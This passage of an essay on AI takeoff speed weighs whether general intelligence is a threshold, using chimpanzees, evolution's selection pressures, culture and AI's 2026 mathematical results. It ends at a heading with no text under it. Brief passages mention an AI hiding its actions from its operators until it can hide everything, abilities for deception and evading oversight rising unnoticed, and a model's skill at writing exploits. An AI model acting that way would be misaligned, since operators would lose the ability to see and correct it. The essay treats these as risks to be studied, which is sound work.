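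The second objection is that animals may run the same algorithm as people, but with poorer content. Ruthenis granted that this is possible, because a weak general intelligence would be very hard to distinguish from a large collection of specialised skills. This concession seriously weakens his argument, because if chimpanzees might already have general intelligence, the gap between them and humans is no longer evidence of what happens when a mind acquires it.

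The board-game example also doesn't separate planning from language. Nobody can explain rules to a chimpanzee, so its failure to learn from an explanation isn't evidence about how it plans. Experiments without words have had mixed results. At Ngamba Island, some chimpanzees changed their choice when they learned that their "food" was only a picture. They were using new information before any reward had taught them to, which Ruthenis's description of animal learning doesn't allow for. But most chimpanzees that had mastered the trap task failed when the experimenters changed what the trap did, as he would expect.

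The two of them ended by debating which theory was simpler. cfoster0 asked why anyone should add general intelligence, as a binary property, to the explanation if language and culture could explain the gap on their own. Ruthenis said that the two explanations are the same, because no species could have language and culture without general intelligence. That makes his theory hard to test against its rival, since any effect of culture then counts as an effect of general intelligence.

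Other readers doubted that general intelligence was binary. One wrote that trying to treat it as binary led either to doubting that humans have it or to believing that most animals and language models do. Another thought it strange to score GPT-4 as zero and suggested a sum like the one for a chain of learners, 1/(1 − *r*), which rises ever faster as *r* grows and becomes infinite at *r* = 1. Such a system would improve continuously but still have a sharp threshold at that point.

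### A change in mechanism before a jump in ability

Ruthenis argues that a mind can become general before it becomes powerful. Its mechanism changes when the general planning algorithm first comes together, and its ability jumps later, when it starts to make full use of that algorithm. At first the algorithm may have little working memory and run only some of the time, instinct may override it, and the mind may lack practice in using it. He cites humans, who hunted and gathered for thousands of years after their brains had reached modern size.

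This would explain why farming and science arrived so late, but it also weakens the warning about AI. If people took so long to exploit their new ability, AI developers might have time to study an early, weak general intelligence and learn how to control it. Ruthenis replies that such a system would still run mostly on its old specialised skills, so experiments on it would teach developers about those skills rather than its general intelligence. He adds that it might not stay weak for long, because early humans had small populations and no libraries, whereas a new AI system would begin with enormous computing power and a huge stock of knowledge. He thinks it could get from the mechanism to the ability in a few steps of a single training run.

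One commenter asked why the jump should carry AI past human level, since humans supposedly have the property and mostly can't take over the world. Ruthenis replied that there is no reason for it to stop exactly where humans did. That is fair, but the theory also gives no reason to expect it to go much further. How far AI would jump depends on how much unused computing power and knowledge it had, and we can't infer that from the property being binary.

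### Egan's theorem and the immortal mouse

Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had rejected the idea of human universality, although he broadly agrees with Ruthenis about the danger. He was discussing *Schild's Ladder*, a 2002 novel by Greg Egan in which people have proved a "General Intelligence Theorem". It states that a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable. Egan's characters run on fast computers, but the book has no superintelligences, because in its world no mind can be more general than a human one.

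The theorem would imply that humans have already crossed the threshold. One could then argue that crossing it gave humans their large advantage over chimpanzees, and that AI could not make a comparable gain over humans because the threshold can be crossed only once.

Yudkowsky traces the theorem to the same source as Ruthenis's analogy, and his reply applies to both. Some people never manage to understand linear algebra. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could use an endless paper tape to simulate by hand a machine that simulates the mathematician John von Neumann. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person moving the symbols would not. An immortal mouse with enough tape would also be universal in this sense.

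A person who carried out one step every second, without sleep, would complete about three billion steps in a century, which is roughly the number of cycles a single core of a laptop processor completes in one second. A property that a mouse and a supercomputer could in principle share can't explain why one achieves more than the other.

Yudkowsky focuses on whether a mind contains representations suited to a problem, as a mathematician's mind does for linear algebra. A mind would cross a true threshold of generality if it could quickly create such representations for almost any solvable problem, perhaps by rewriting its own code. Humans can't do that, so he concludes that if the threshold exists, "we are under that threshold, not over it." He therefore prefers to say that humans have significantly more generally applicable intelligence than chimpanzees, rather than that they have general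 intelligence.

On this view, AI may well have a threshold ahead, but it is one that humans never crossed. The gap between chimpanzees and people is therefore poor evidence of how much AI would gain by crossing it.

*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects examples of things that people cannot learn. In a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, a surgeon cuts the million or so nerve fibres that run from each eye to the brain and reconnects them in a scrambled but fixed order. LeCun argues that even an infant would never learn to see as well as before, because the visual cortex has local wiring that depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. The scrambling loses no information, and a learning program that didn't depend on the original order would be unaffected. Another example, from the AI researcher François Chollet, is that people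 are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest point next.

Ruthenis could answer that a person with paper and patience can compute a long route, or unscramble the image pixel by pixel. But this answer again relies on an endless tape, and the person still would not see the image. LeCun also answers the claim that people have never met anything they could not model, saying that "we can't imagine tasks that are outside of our comprehension". If there are things we can't model, we would tend to overlook them or take them for noise. Yudkowsky makes a related point about technology. Every future invention we can imagine seems to be within our grasp, but this could be because we can't imagine the ones that aren't.

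Yampolskiy defines a truly general system as one that can learn anything that any agent can learn. Such a system would already be superintelligent, and he concludes that a fast takeoff follows from the definitions. The definition sets a standard far above human ability, but a fast takeoff doesn't follow, because developers could still approach that standard slowly.

### The search for a human-only mechanism

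If humans have a special mechanism, psychologists should be able to find tasks that depend on it. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli (2008) propose a candidate mechanism in *Darwin's Mistake*. They accept that animals notice relations they can perceive, such as two objects looking alike, but argue that only humans reason about relations between relations, as in an analogy.

In the usual test of whether an animal understands relations, it sees a pair of identical shapes, such as two circles, and chooses between another identical pair, such as two stars, and a mismatched pair. Neither option contains a circle, so the animal has to match "same" with "same". Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson gave a version of the test to 29 baboons, and six learned it after many thousands of trials. Two hooded crows later passed without any training on pairs, although they had already learned to match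 single items. Penn and colleagues had already argued that an animal could pass such tests without any idea of a relation. Two identical shapes look less varied than two different ones, so the animal could just match the amount of variety.

An animal's failure at analogies is just as hard to interpret. Cantlon and Piantadosi would say that an analogy requires holding four items in mind at once, so an animal with less memory would fail even if it had the same mechanism.

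Recursion, the other well-known candidate, means placing something inside another thing of the same kind, as with the clause "the cat chased" in "the mouse the cat chased escaped". Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested in 2002 that it might be the only part of the language faculty unique to humans. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues, including Cantlon and Piantadosi, tested this in 2020 with brackets on a touchscreen. Participants learned to touch some sets of brackets in a nested order, with one pair inside another, and then had to order new combinations. Adults did best, both in the United States and among the Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon. Children of three and four often produced nested orders too, as did macaques after extra training. In 2022 Diana Liao and colleagues repeated the test with two crows, which did about as well as the children and also handled three pairs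 of brackets.

The psychologist Arnaud Rey objects that the animals could have learned which symbol tends to follow which, without grasping the nesting. With only two crows and three monkeys tested, nobody can rule that out. But the same objection applies to children's nested brackets, and the results show no clean break between humans and other animals. The difference in how much training they need is much more striking. People pick up such patterns in minutes and build languages on them, while most baboons never learned the matching task. That looks more like a large difference in degree than a missing mental component, though someone who strongly believes in such a component could say the animals found a slow way to work around its absence.

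### Language models as a test

Language models offer a different kind of evidence, because developers keep making new ones and anybody can test them. In 2023, Ruthenis thought that they had a vast store of skills but couldn't form new ones. Suppose someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj. It answers 2, although the word was surely not in its training data. Ruthenis explained that training had given the model a general skill for handling variables, with blanks for a name and a value. Broader skills would cover solving equations, and broader ones still would cover mathematical reasoning in general. The model would handle every prompt by filling in the blanks in skills it already had. In psychologists' terms, it would have crystallised intelligence (stored knowledge and skills) but no fluid intelligence (the ability to work out something unfamiliar).

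His evidence was that the models' ideas all seemed stale. They had produced no scientific breakthroughs and no business plans that upended the economy. He put the chance that GPT-4 had even a weak general intelligence at under 2%.

Ruthenis admitted that this was hard to check, because the models had so many skills that a problem which looked new might be a blend of two familiar ones. A reader suggested testing them on invented games and fresh competition problems. Ruthenis preferred a longer test, which would take an obscure branch of mathematics, remove everything after a certain date from the training data, and then lead the model in small steps through the later discoveries. No step would need genius, but the last discovery would be too far to reach in one leap, so the model could get there only by inventing ideas and then building on them.

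AI models quickly improved at solving new puzzles. Chollet's ARC puzzles require the solver to infer an unstated rule from a few examples of coloured grids. GPT-4o solved about 5% of a held-back set, and in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 76%. ARC's organisers have since released harder versions. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

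Open research problems are a harder test because there is no known answer for a model to remember. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He called it a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving" in a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). That summer OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Each solution cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Another model, GPT-5.4 Pro, found a proof by continuing with a method that everyone working on the subject since a 1935 paper by Paul Erdős had abandoned at the first step.

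On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he developed with Claude, runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent groups confirmed it the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, people using AI had solved hundreds of other long-standing problems since September.

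### Proofs and new ideas

Ruthenis's 2023 description no longer fits, at least as he stated it, because language models have taken part in major breakthroughs. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he predicted that the existing approach to AI would not lead to general intelligence and that reports of AI innovation would turn out to be misleading. He did not expect models to solve mathematics, but wrote that if they did, it "might invalidate the rest of my predictions".

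A second post from 2025, *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers*, takes the same view of general intelligence and gives a reason why success in mathematics might not be evidence of it. A human mathematician can keep only about seven things in mind and learn a limited amount in a lifetime, and so often has to invent a new concept to make a problem manageable. A language model can hold far more information at once and draw on far more theorems, so it might reach the same proof by finding an obscure trick that happens to fit. Models could then become superhuman at proving statements but remain unable to invent something like probability theory or quantum mechanics. The post appeared before the Riemann proof, so this argument was not devised to explain that proof away.

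The question then is whether the new proofs contain new ideas. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March 2026 that people prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected it to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A model could still find a new connection by combining existing knowledge, but the sceptics say models can't create a new type of mathematics.

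So far the evidence points both ways. In October, OpenAI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that this proof used many things "that people had toyed with" but had not put together. His first impression was that the November proof relied on something completely different. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of an older argument by Stepanov, in an account that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge chose the direction, which was to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting. He says that Claude then far outpaced him, and that dozens of its steps left him in awe. Nobody yet fully understands the proof, as James Maynard, also of Oxford, noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so mathematicians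 may need months to say how much of it is new.

In a proof this long, though, it is hard to distinguish combining old ideas from having new ones. A long argument needs intermediate results, and the later steps have to build on them. The ability to produce and use such results is much of what Ruthenis's test with the obscure branch of mathematics would have measured. His test also had a person direct the work, as Alpöge did here. The main difference is that the training data was not controlled here, so nobody can be sure how far the proof goes beyond what the model already knew.

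### No threshold, one behind or one ahead

cfoster0's position comes out of this in good shape. Abilities that people once thought required a core of general intelligence, such as playing strategic games, using language and now proving famous theorems, have arrived one after another in systems that developers improved by degrees. If there is no binary property, this is what one would expect.

The same record also fits a threshold that AI has already crossed. Ruthenis said that a weak general intelligence would look almost the same as a very advanced system that lacked general intelligence, so some model could have crossed the threshold in 2024 or 2025 without anyone noticing. Someone who accepts his theory could interpret the progress in mathematics as the jump in ability that followed. If so, crossing the threshold did not immediately produce a system that people could not study or correct,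 and that prospect was the main reason to fear the crossing.

Those who think the threshold is still ahead can point to the models' odd mistakes. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* lists miscounting the letters in "strawberry" and falling for slightly altered riddles. Developers fix each example, but as of 2025 new ones of the same type kept turning up. The post gives a 5% chance that language models are already generally intelligent, 10% that they will suddenly become so, and 85% that they never will. In that last case, only some other design would cross the threshold, which the post predicts will happen within about ten years. Even then, a sudden leap isn't certain. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that new approaches have so far let existing trends continue after an old approach stopped producing gains.

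The post makes one prediction that could distinguish between these views. If models cross a threshold of general intelligence, their silly mistakes should all disappear abruptly, because a single missing ability was causing them. If there is no such ability, the mistakes should become rarer one type at a time, and some may never go away, just as people still make some.

The practical danger may not depend on whether general intelligence is all or nothing. Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by saying, in a remark thezvi also quotes, that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. A system that could build better AI would matter a great deal even if it never invented a new branch of science and still made mistakes counting the letters in a word.

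## What evolution selected for and what AI developers select for

Developers can train an AI system on almost any task whose results they can test, and they choose tasks that resemble the work they want done. Evolution did not select our ancestors for skill at mathematics or engineering. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) uses this difference to explain why human ability rose so abruptly and why the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly.

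He was writing about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He expects somebody to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and he thinks that version would already transform the world. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because by the standards of biology they are only slightly worse versions of humans, yet they haven't transformed the world.

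### The changing selection pressures argument

Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee problem has become known as the changing selection pressures argument. It runs as follows:

1. Natural selection steadily improves whatever helps an animal leave offspring in its present surroundings.
2. Making technology, doing science and accumulating culture did little for a chimpanzee's reproductive success. There was some overlap with the skills that did help, or humans would never have evolved.
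3. An ability outside the target can therefore lag far behind what the species' brain could support, and a few simple changes might improve it enormously.
4. When an animal's way of life changes, the neglected ability may begin to pay. Selection then picks up the easy improvements in quick succession.
5. AI developers select for usefulness throughout. They should leave no such store of easy improvements, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

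In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When the chief executive creates one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight. Such a jump can happen only in a company that spent years not caring about profit.

Intelligence helped humans take over the world, but Christiano argues that this doesn't show evolution selected for it. Selection can't favor a trait because it will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain very little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a great deal.

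AI Impacts argues that evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, and that on this measure humans may not have outdone earlier hominids by more than those hominids outdid other animals. Christiano likewise thinks that humans have a smaller advantage over chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for. Carlsmith goes further and suspects that a lone, untaught human would often fare worse than a chimpanzee. If they are right, humans made no great jump in the kind of success evolution was selecting for.

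### How much one case can teach

Christiano also uses probability theory to argue that there is a limit to what we can learn from the human case. If his story is true, human ability would have risen abruptly whether or not intelligence has a threshold. So the more probable his story was to begin with, the less we can learn about intelligence from the abrupt rise.

The size of the limit follows from Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the probability of the story before anyone looks at the human case, and suppose that the story, if true, guarantees an abrupt rise. Then the chance of an abrupt rise is at least *p* even if there is no threshold. If there is one, the chance is at most 1. Learning that the rise was abrupt multiplies the odds of a threshold by the ratio of these two chances, which cannot exceed 1/*p*. For someone who starts out 10% confident in a threshold (an invented figure), the limits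 are:

| Prior probability of Christiano's story | The odds can grow by at most | Confidence in a threshold rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 times | 12% |
| 50% | 2 times | 18% |
| 20% | 5 times | 36% |
| 5% | 20 times | 69% |

So the human case could still be strong evidence for a threshold if Christiano's story was improbable. Yudkowsky thinks it was, because theories that explain away the few awkward cases often don't deserve a high prior probability. Christiano developed his story knowing how human evolution turned out, and hindsight makes such stories seem more likely than they were. But the story relies on ordinary biology, and few people doubt that selection lacks foresight or that an animal's surroundings can change which skills are useful. It is doubtful whether these facts would lead one to expect a rise in ability as large as the one from chimpanzee-like apes to people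 who reached the Moon.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about *Takeoff speeds* in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepted that evolution had not been selecting for general usefulness, and that AI's path should therefore look at least somewhat different. But he thought the human case still reveals something about which minds are possible.

He reasons that natural selection adds a modest number of genes at a time. It shaped human brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, but those brains could also design nuclear plants once people had developed ways of thinking that needed no new genes. So a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have made many kinds of task possible at once. Whatever evolution was selecting for, the space of possible designs contains such changes, and AI developers might come across one too.

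This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the selection story makes the human case irrelevant. But Christiano already says in his third step that simple changes could have made chimpanzees far better at technology or culture. The two disagree about whether such changes will still be available for AI systems that developers have spent years making more useful. The human case can't settle this, because nobody had been improving apes for usefulness. It also doesn't show that the small change improved reasoning, since better copying or more teachers could also have made many kinds of task possible.

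Yudkowsky's other main objection is that a slightly worse system can have a much smaller effect. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but less than 10% of the human effect on the world. He also suggests that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. Such precursors may achieve little because the missing part is essential, or because only complete success is useful. For example, an AI system that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to hold off acting until it could hide everything.

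Christiano expects jumps mainly where people have not yet tried very hard. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump in performance to a large laboratory taking over a problem on which an individual programmer could previously set the record, and he thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He doubted that anyone could repeat this in an industry that had invested hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

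Yudkowsky complained that Christiano never worked out how ability should grow with investment. In his view, Christiano only pointed out that evolution was different and then assumed by default that progress is smooth. The complaint is fair if the selection argument is meant to show that AI will progress smoothly. It is weaker if the argument only gives a reason to discount the human case. Any confidence in smooth progress would then have to rest on other evidence, such as the history of other technologies.

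### Small steps and cliffs

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* restates Yudkowsky's point using a landscape in which each place is a possible design for a mind and the height of the ground is that mind's ability. Evolution moves across this landscape in small steps. So does gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the network's error. If small steps produced a sudden rise in ability, the landscape must have a cliff there.

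The post argues that selecting directly for intelligence might make sudden rises in it more likely. Both methods tend to move in the direction that improves their target fastest, so they are more likely to reach a point where that target rises sharply than a method that moves for other reasons. This reverses Christiano's conclusion, although the post allows that the opposite could happen, depending on how intelligence varies across possible designs, and that nobody knows enough about this.

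A commenter defended Christiano by questioning whether there was a discontinuity in intelligence at all. If selection for general intelligence began only late in our history, steady gains could have been possible long before they occurred. The increase would look sudden compared with hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution, but not compared with the few million years in which it took place.

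Steady progress in AI could still be uncomfortably fast. Alexander notes that the seven million or so years since the split from chimpanzees are a tiny part of the 500 million since the Cambrian period, when most major animal groups appeared. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 would be about one year. He rightly calls this comparison very forced, since the two timescales are unrelated. He also notes that neuron numbers grew about as much from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees as from chimpanzees to humans, but the earlier increase had no comparable effect. Yudkowsky could answer that only the later increase crossed a threshold, and Christiano could answer that the relevant skills only became useful then. Alexander finished the exchange persuaded that the chimpanzee case shouldn't be treated as strong evidence.

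### Would chimpanzees bred for culture progress smoothly?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and examined it more closely than anyone had before. He concentrated on culture because early forms of it are easier to recognise than early forms of science. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems. He stressed that both numbers were very rough.

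Ngo thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills, but seriously lack cultural ones, such as language, imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can form words, have not developed a simple language of their own. He considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was to be the most important:

| Why other species lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's estimate | What it would suggest for AI |
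|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use until a species' other abilities are near human level | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly even when developers aim at it |
| Selection does not directly favour the skills | 45% | The human jump came from what evolution was selecting for, as Christiano argues |
| The skills are too complex for a species whose other abilities are below human level | 15% | New abilities could come quickly once a system has the skills they depend on |

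The argument that culture was of little use at first rests partly on Lewis and Laland's work on copying. Ngo also cites Robin Dunbar's research, which suggests that human brains grew because people had to manage larger social groups. This is relevant because culture may be worth much more in a large group. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, social learning had great difficulty getting started where most individuals learned alone, which also supports the argument.

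The best reason to think selection didn't favour cultural skills is that they need more than one party. A speaker gains nothing without a listener, and the listener has to trust the speaker. But many animals help one another despite similar problems, often because the helping began among relatives, and language could have begun that way too. Ngo still gave the highest estimate to the explanation that selection didn't favour these skills, because he could imagine breeders producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills in a few thousand years. As for complexity, infants learn language so easily that the ability looks like a sophisticated adaptation, but nobody knows how much of it depends on abilities apes already have.

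In the comments, Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which breeders keep selecting the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until the monkeys build one. Christiano would expect a much smoother path than the one humans took. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a path similar to the human one.

The arithmetic of copying suggests that each could be right about a different measure. Breeders might raise the monkeys' copying fidelity slightly each generation, as Christiano would expect. The monkeys' stock of skills would level off at a low number while fidelity was below the tipping point, and would keep growing once fidelity passed it. Whether this counts as smooth depends on whether one measures the monkeys' copying fidelity or the culture they eventually develop.

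### Could developers make the same mistake?

Even if evolution overlooked something simple, the argument depends on AI developers doing better than evolution. Ngo doubts they will. AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) set out their limits, and other sciences have had equally large oversights. He also doubts that anyone would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from cultural learning without having seen an example. AI researchers have humans as an example but have made little progress in understanding how human intelligence works.

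Developers may know which ability a system lacks and still be unable to train for it. They choose a neural network's training tasks and feedback, but an automatic process adjusts its parameters. If the feedback is poor or the tasks are wrong, the system will acquire different abilities from the ones developers wanted, which Ngo calls capabilities misspecification. Developers might train a system on whatever seems to require intelligence and is easy to measure, and hope that its skills carry over to other work, as GPT-3's did. They could then go years without selecting directly for an important ability, just as evolution did not select directly for culture in apes. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises the same worry and notes that AI researchers have mostly used narrow stand-ins for intelligence.

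Christiano grants that the target of selection can shift abruptly within a single training process, but denies that this happens across the field, where many groups are looking for anything that makes their systems more useful. Ngo accepts that this has been true so far, but expects the problem to grow as systems become more general and harder to understand.

Ngo also gives a reason to expect AI's usefulness to grow smoothly even if developers miss something big. People can do whatever an AI system can't, so a system with serious gaps can still be very valuable. An animal in the wild, by contrast, has to manage every part of its life, and one that made excellent tools but was bad at avoiding predators would not live long. Uneven AI systems can earn money, which gives developers a reason to build them and a chance to notice what the systems lack.

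### Why 85% is the wrong number

A commenter on Ngo's post thought his estimates supported a much stronger conclusion than the cautious one he drew. Christiano's argument works only if the answer to both of Ngo's questions is yes. By Ngo's estimates, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which leaves a 0.85 chance that the argument fails. The commenter asked why Ngo wasn't about 85% confident that Christiano was wrong and Yudkowsky right.

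The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent, but Ngo said they were closely linked. For example, if abilities rise unevenly across the space of possible designs, that affects both what breeders could achieve with apes and how easily developers can find a smooth path. Without independence, the chance that both answers are yes could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, so the chance that at least one is no could be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

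More importantly, refuting a reply to an argument does not prove the argument's conclusion. As the commenter acknowledged, the human case could still be weak evidence, for reasons Christiano never gave. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 50% if Christiano's reply fails and 20% if it succeeds. If the reply has an 85% chance of failing, the overall chance of a fast takeoff is 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 20%, or about 46%, which is far below 85%.

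Ngo said he had shifted only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff because he was several levels deep in a debate about one argument among many. At each level he became less sure that he was still discussing the right thing, and he was ignoring most of what bears on takeoff speed.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that a yes to the first question might instead be evidence for a fast takeoff, because if simple changes could transform a chimpanzee, perhaps they could transform an AI system too. Ngo then explained that by simple changes he meant those that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce. The original wording does not make this clear, so multiplying the two numbers may not measure support for Christiano.

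### Not trying, as distinct from trying badly

Shah disagreed with Ngo mainly about what had gone wrong in evolution. Ngo described it as an oversight and asked whether human researchers would make similar ones. Shah said that Christiano's argument does not depend on researchers being cleverer than evolution, because evolution was selecting for something other than culture or intelligence, not trying and failing to produce them. Even if AI developers were as clumsy as evolution, Shah would expect usefulness to rise continuously as long as they kept judging systems by how useful they were.

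He illustrated this with a physics student who eventually needs abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast because of years of practice with related mathematics. The student's ability in algebra would jump suddenly, without a similar jump in physics. It would be odd to call the earlier lack of algebra a mistake, because the student had not been trying to learn it.

Ngo replied that culture eventually helps survival a great deal, so one could equally say that evolution selects for fitness but does it badly. Shah thought this hid the real disagreement, and asked whether a single monkey with slightly more culture than the others would have more offspring. If it wouldn't, selection would not favor more culture, even if a whole species of such monkeys might have benefited greatly.

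Shah's version of the argument is easier to test because it depends more on what AI researchers reward than on how clever they are. He told Ngo that he would find a jump more believable if someone showed that developers were not really selecting for intelligence. Capabilities misspecification is an argument that they are not, and it is stronger the more training tasks differ from the abilities that matter.

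### Targets and side effects in 2025 and 2026

If Christiano is right, abilities that developers train for should improve fairly steadily, while others may jump. By 2025, developers were training their leading models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, especially in programming and mathematics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, says the model improves in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. Customers pay for all three, so Anthropic had reason to train for them, though the improvements alone don't show that it did.

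In 2021, OpenAI's Codex could write simple programs, but Christiano did not think it was useful yet. He told Yudkowsky that he expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would speed up programming considerably long before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. Programmers then got several years of flawed but increasingly useful assistants, which broadly fits Christiano's prediction and does not contradict Yudkowsky's much looser one.

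Hacking is the clearest recent example of an ability that improved without developers aiming for it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws unknown to the software's makers and write programs to exploit them. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026), these skills came from general improvements in reasoning and in understanding code rather than from training aimed at them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's skill at writing exploits as a "step-change" over earlier leading models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also judged the model a major advance in exploit development.

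Both sides can cite this case as evidence. The model's hacking ability jumped although it wasn't a training target, which Christiano's argument allows. But the jump came from general improvements, a small version of what Yudkowsky thinks happened when brains that evolved through tasks like making hand axes proved capable of nuclear engineering. The jump is much smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and people, though, and hacking is so close to programming that some carry-over was to be expected.

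The tests also suggest that part of the jump could come from a modest gain in reliability at each step, which can greatly increase the number of long attacks that succeed. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles but significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

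Anthropic (2026) reported that Mythos Preview showed a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, on many benchmarks, not just in hacking. If the leap included abilities that the company was training for, Christiano's distinction between targeted and untargeted abilities can't fully explain it. But a gap between two of one company's models also depends on how much larger or more expensive the new one is and on what competitors have released in between, so it is a poor measure of a sudden jump in the field's overall progress.

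The abilities that developers don't select for may matter most for safety. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect smooth progress in usefulness, but not in hacking, deceiving people or hiding from oversight, which developers mostly don't want and may try to suppress. Anthropic, for example, gave Fable 5.1 safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in cybersecurity and biology. The argument implies that an ability nobody is selecting for can rise abruptly while everything customers pay for improves steadily. People can still see such a rise coming if they think to measure the ability, as AISI has done for hacking since 2023.

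## Whether AI already has the benefit of human culture

Human culture gives a reason to doubt that AI will repeat the human jump, separate from Christiano's argument about what evolution was selecting for. If culture produced most of that jump, AI may have no such jump left to make, because language models learn from recorded human culture from the start.

### Starting with the library

Our ancestors had to build up know-how and the ability to absorb it together, because each was of little use without the other. Language models could learn from a large body of existing human writing, so training rewarded every small gain in the ability to use it. Someone who predicts a jump in AI from the human case therefore has to either deny that culture explains that case or show that a model's ability to use culture will rise suddenly. The record so far doesn't support the second option, since models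 from GPT-2 onwards got better at using text gradually.

The written record is only part of human culture. A model can read how a Netsilik hunter caught seals through the ice, but the hunter learned by being there. Access to the written record wasn't enough for discovery either. The leading models of 2023 had read a large share of what people have written, yet Ruthenis could still complain that they had made no breakthroughs. The argument also assumes that the stock of knowledge stays roughly fixed while models learn to use it, which is becoming less true as AI systems add their own proofs and code.

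### Learning that dies with the animal

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) explains in more detail how culture could have caused the jump. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point out that evolution produced brains that learn far faster than evolution does, and suggest that AI training could likewise produce something that learns faster than training can teach it.

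Pope thinks that the speed of brains mattered so much only because almost all of their learning had been going to waste. In most animals, he writes, the cycle runs as follows:

1. A generation is born and learns throughout its life.
2. It dies, and everything it learned is lost.
3. Because some individuals left more offspring than others, the species' genes shift slightly.

Only the genes carry anything forward. Humans added a step, in which each generation passes on part of its learning before it dies.

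Pope estimates that culture is roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while the genes get one. If culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of the brain's updates, it still carries forward about 120,000 for every genetic one. Our ancestors' brains could have been improving smoothly all along, with little visible effect until they began passing on what they learned.

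Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of dividing it among millions of tiny ones and deleting the results. Training each new model from scratch resembles the death of a generation, but it wastes relatively little because each leading model uses several times as much computation as the last. Suppose, for illustration, that each uses ten times as much. All the earlier models together then used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or one ninth, of the newest model's computation. A developer who could recover all of it would gain 11%, whereas our ancestors gained a factor of 100,000.

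Pope accepts that a fast takeoff could happen in other ways, if AI systems did AI research or sought out new training data, for example by running biological experiments. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump and thinks developers could study both in existing systems first.

### Objections to Pope

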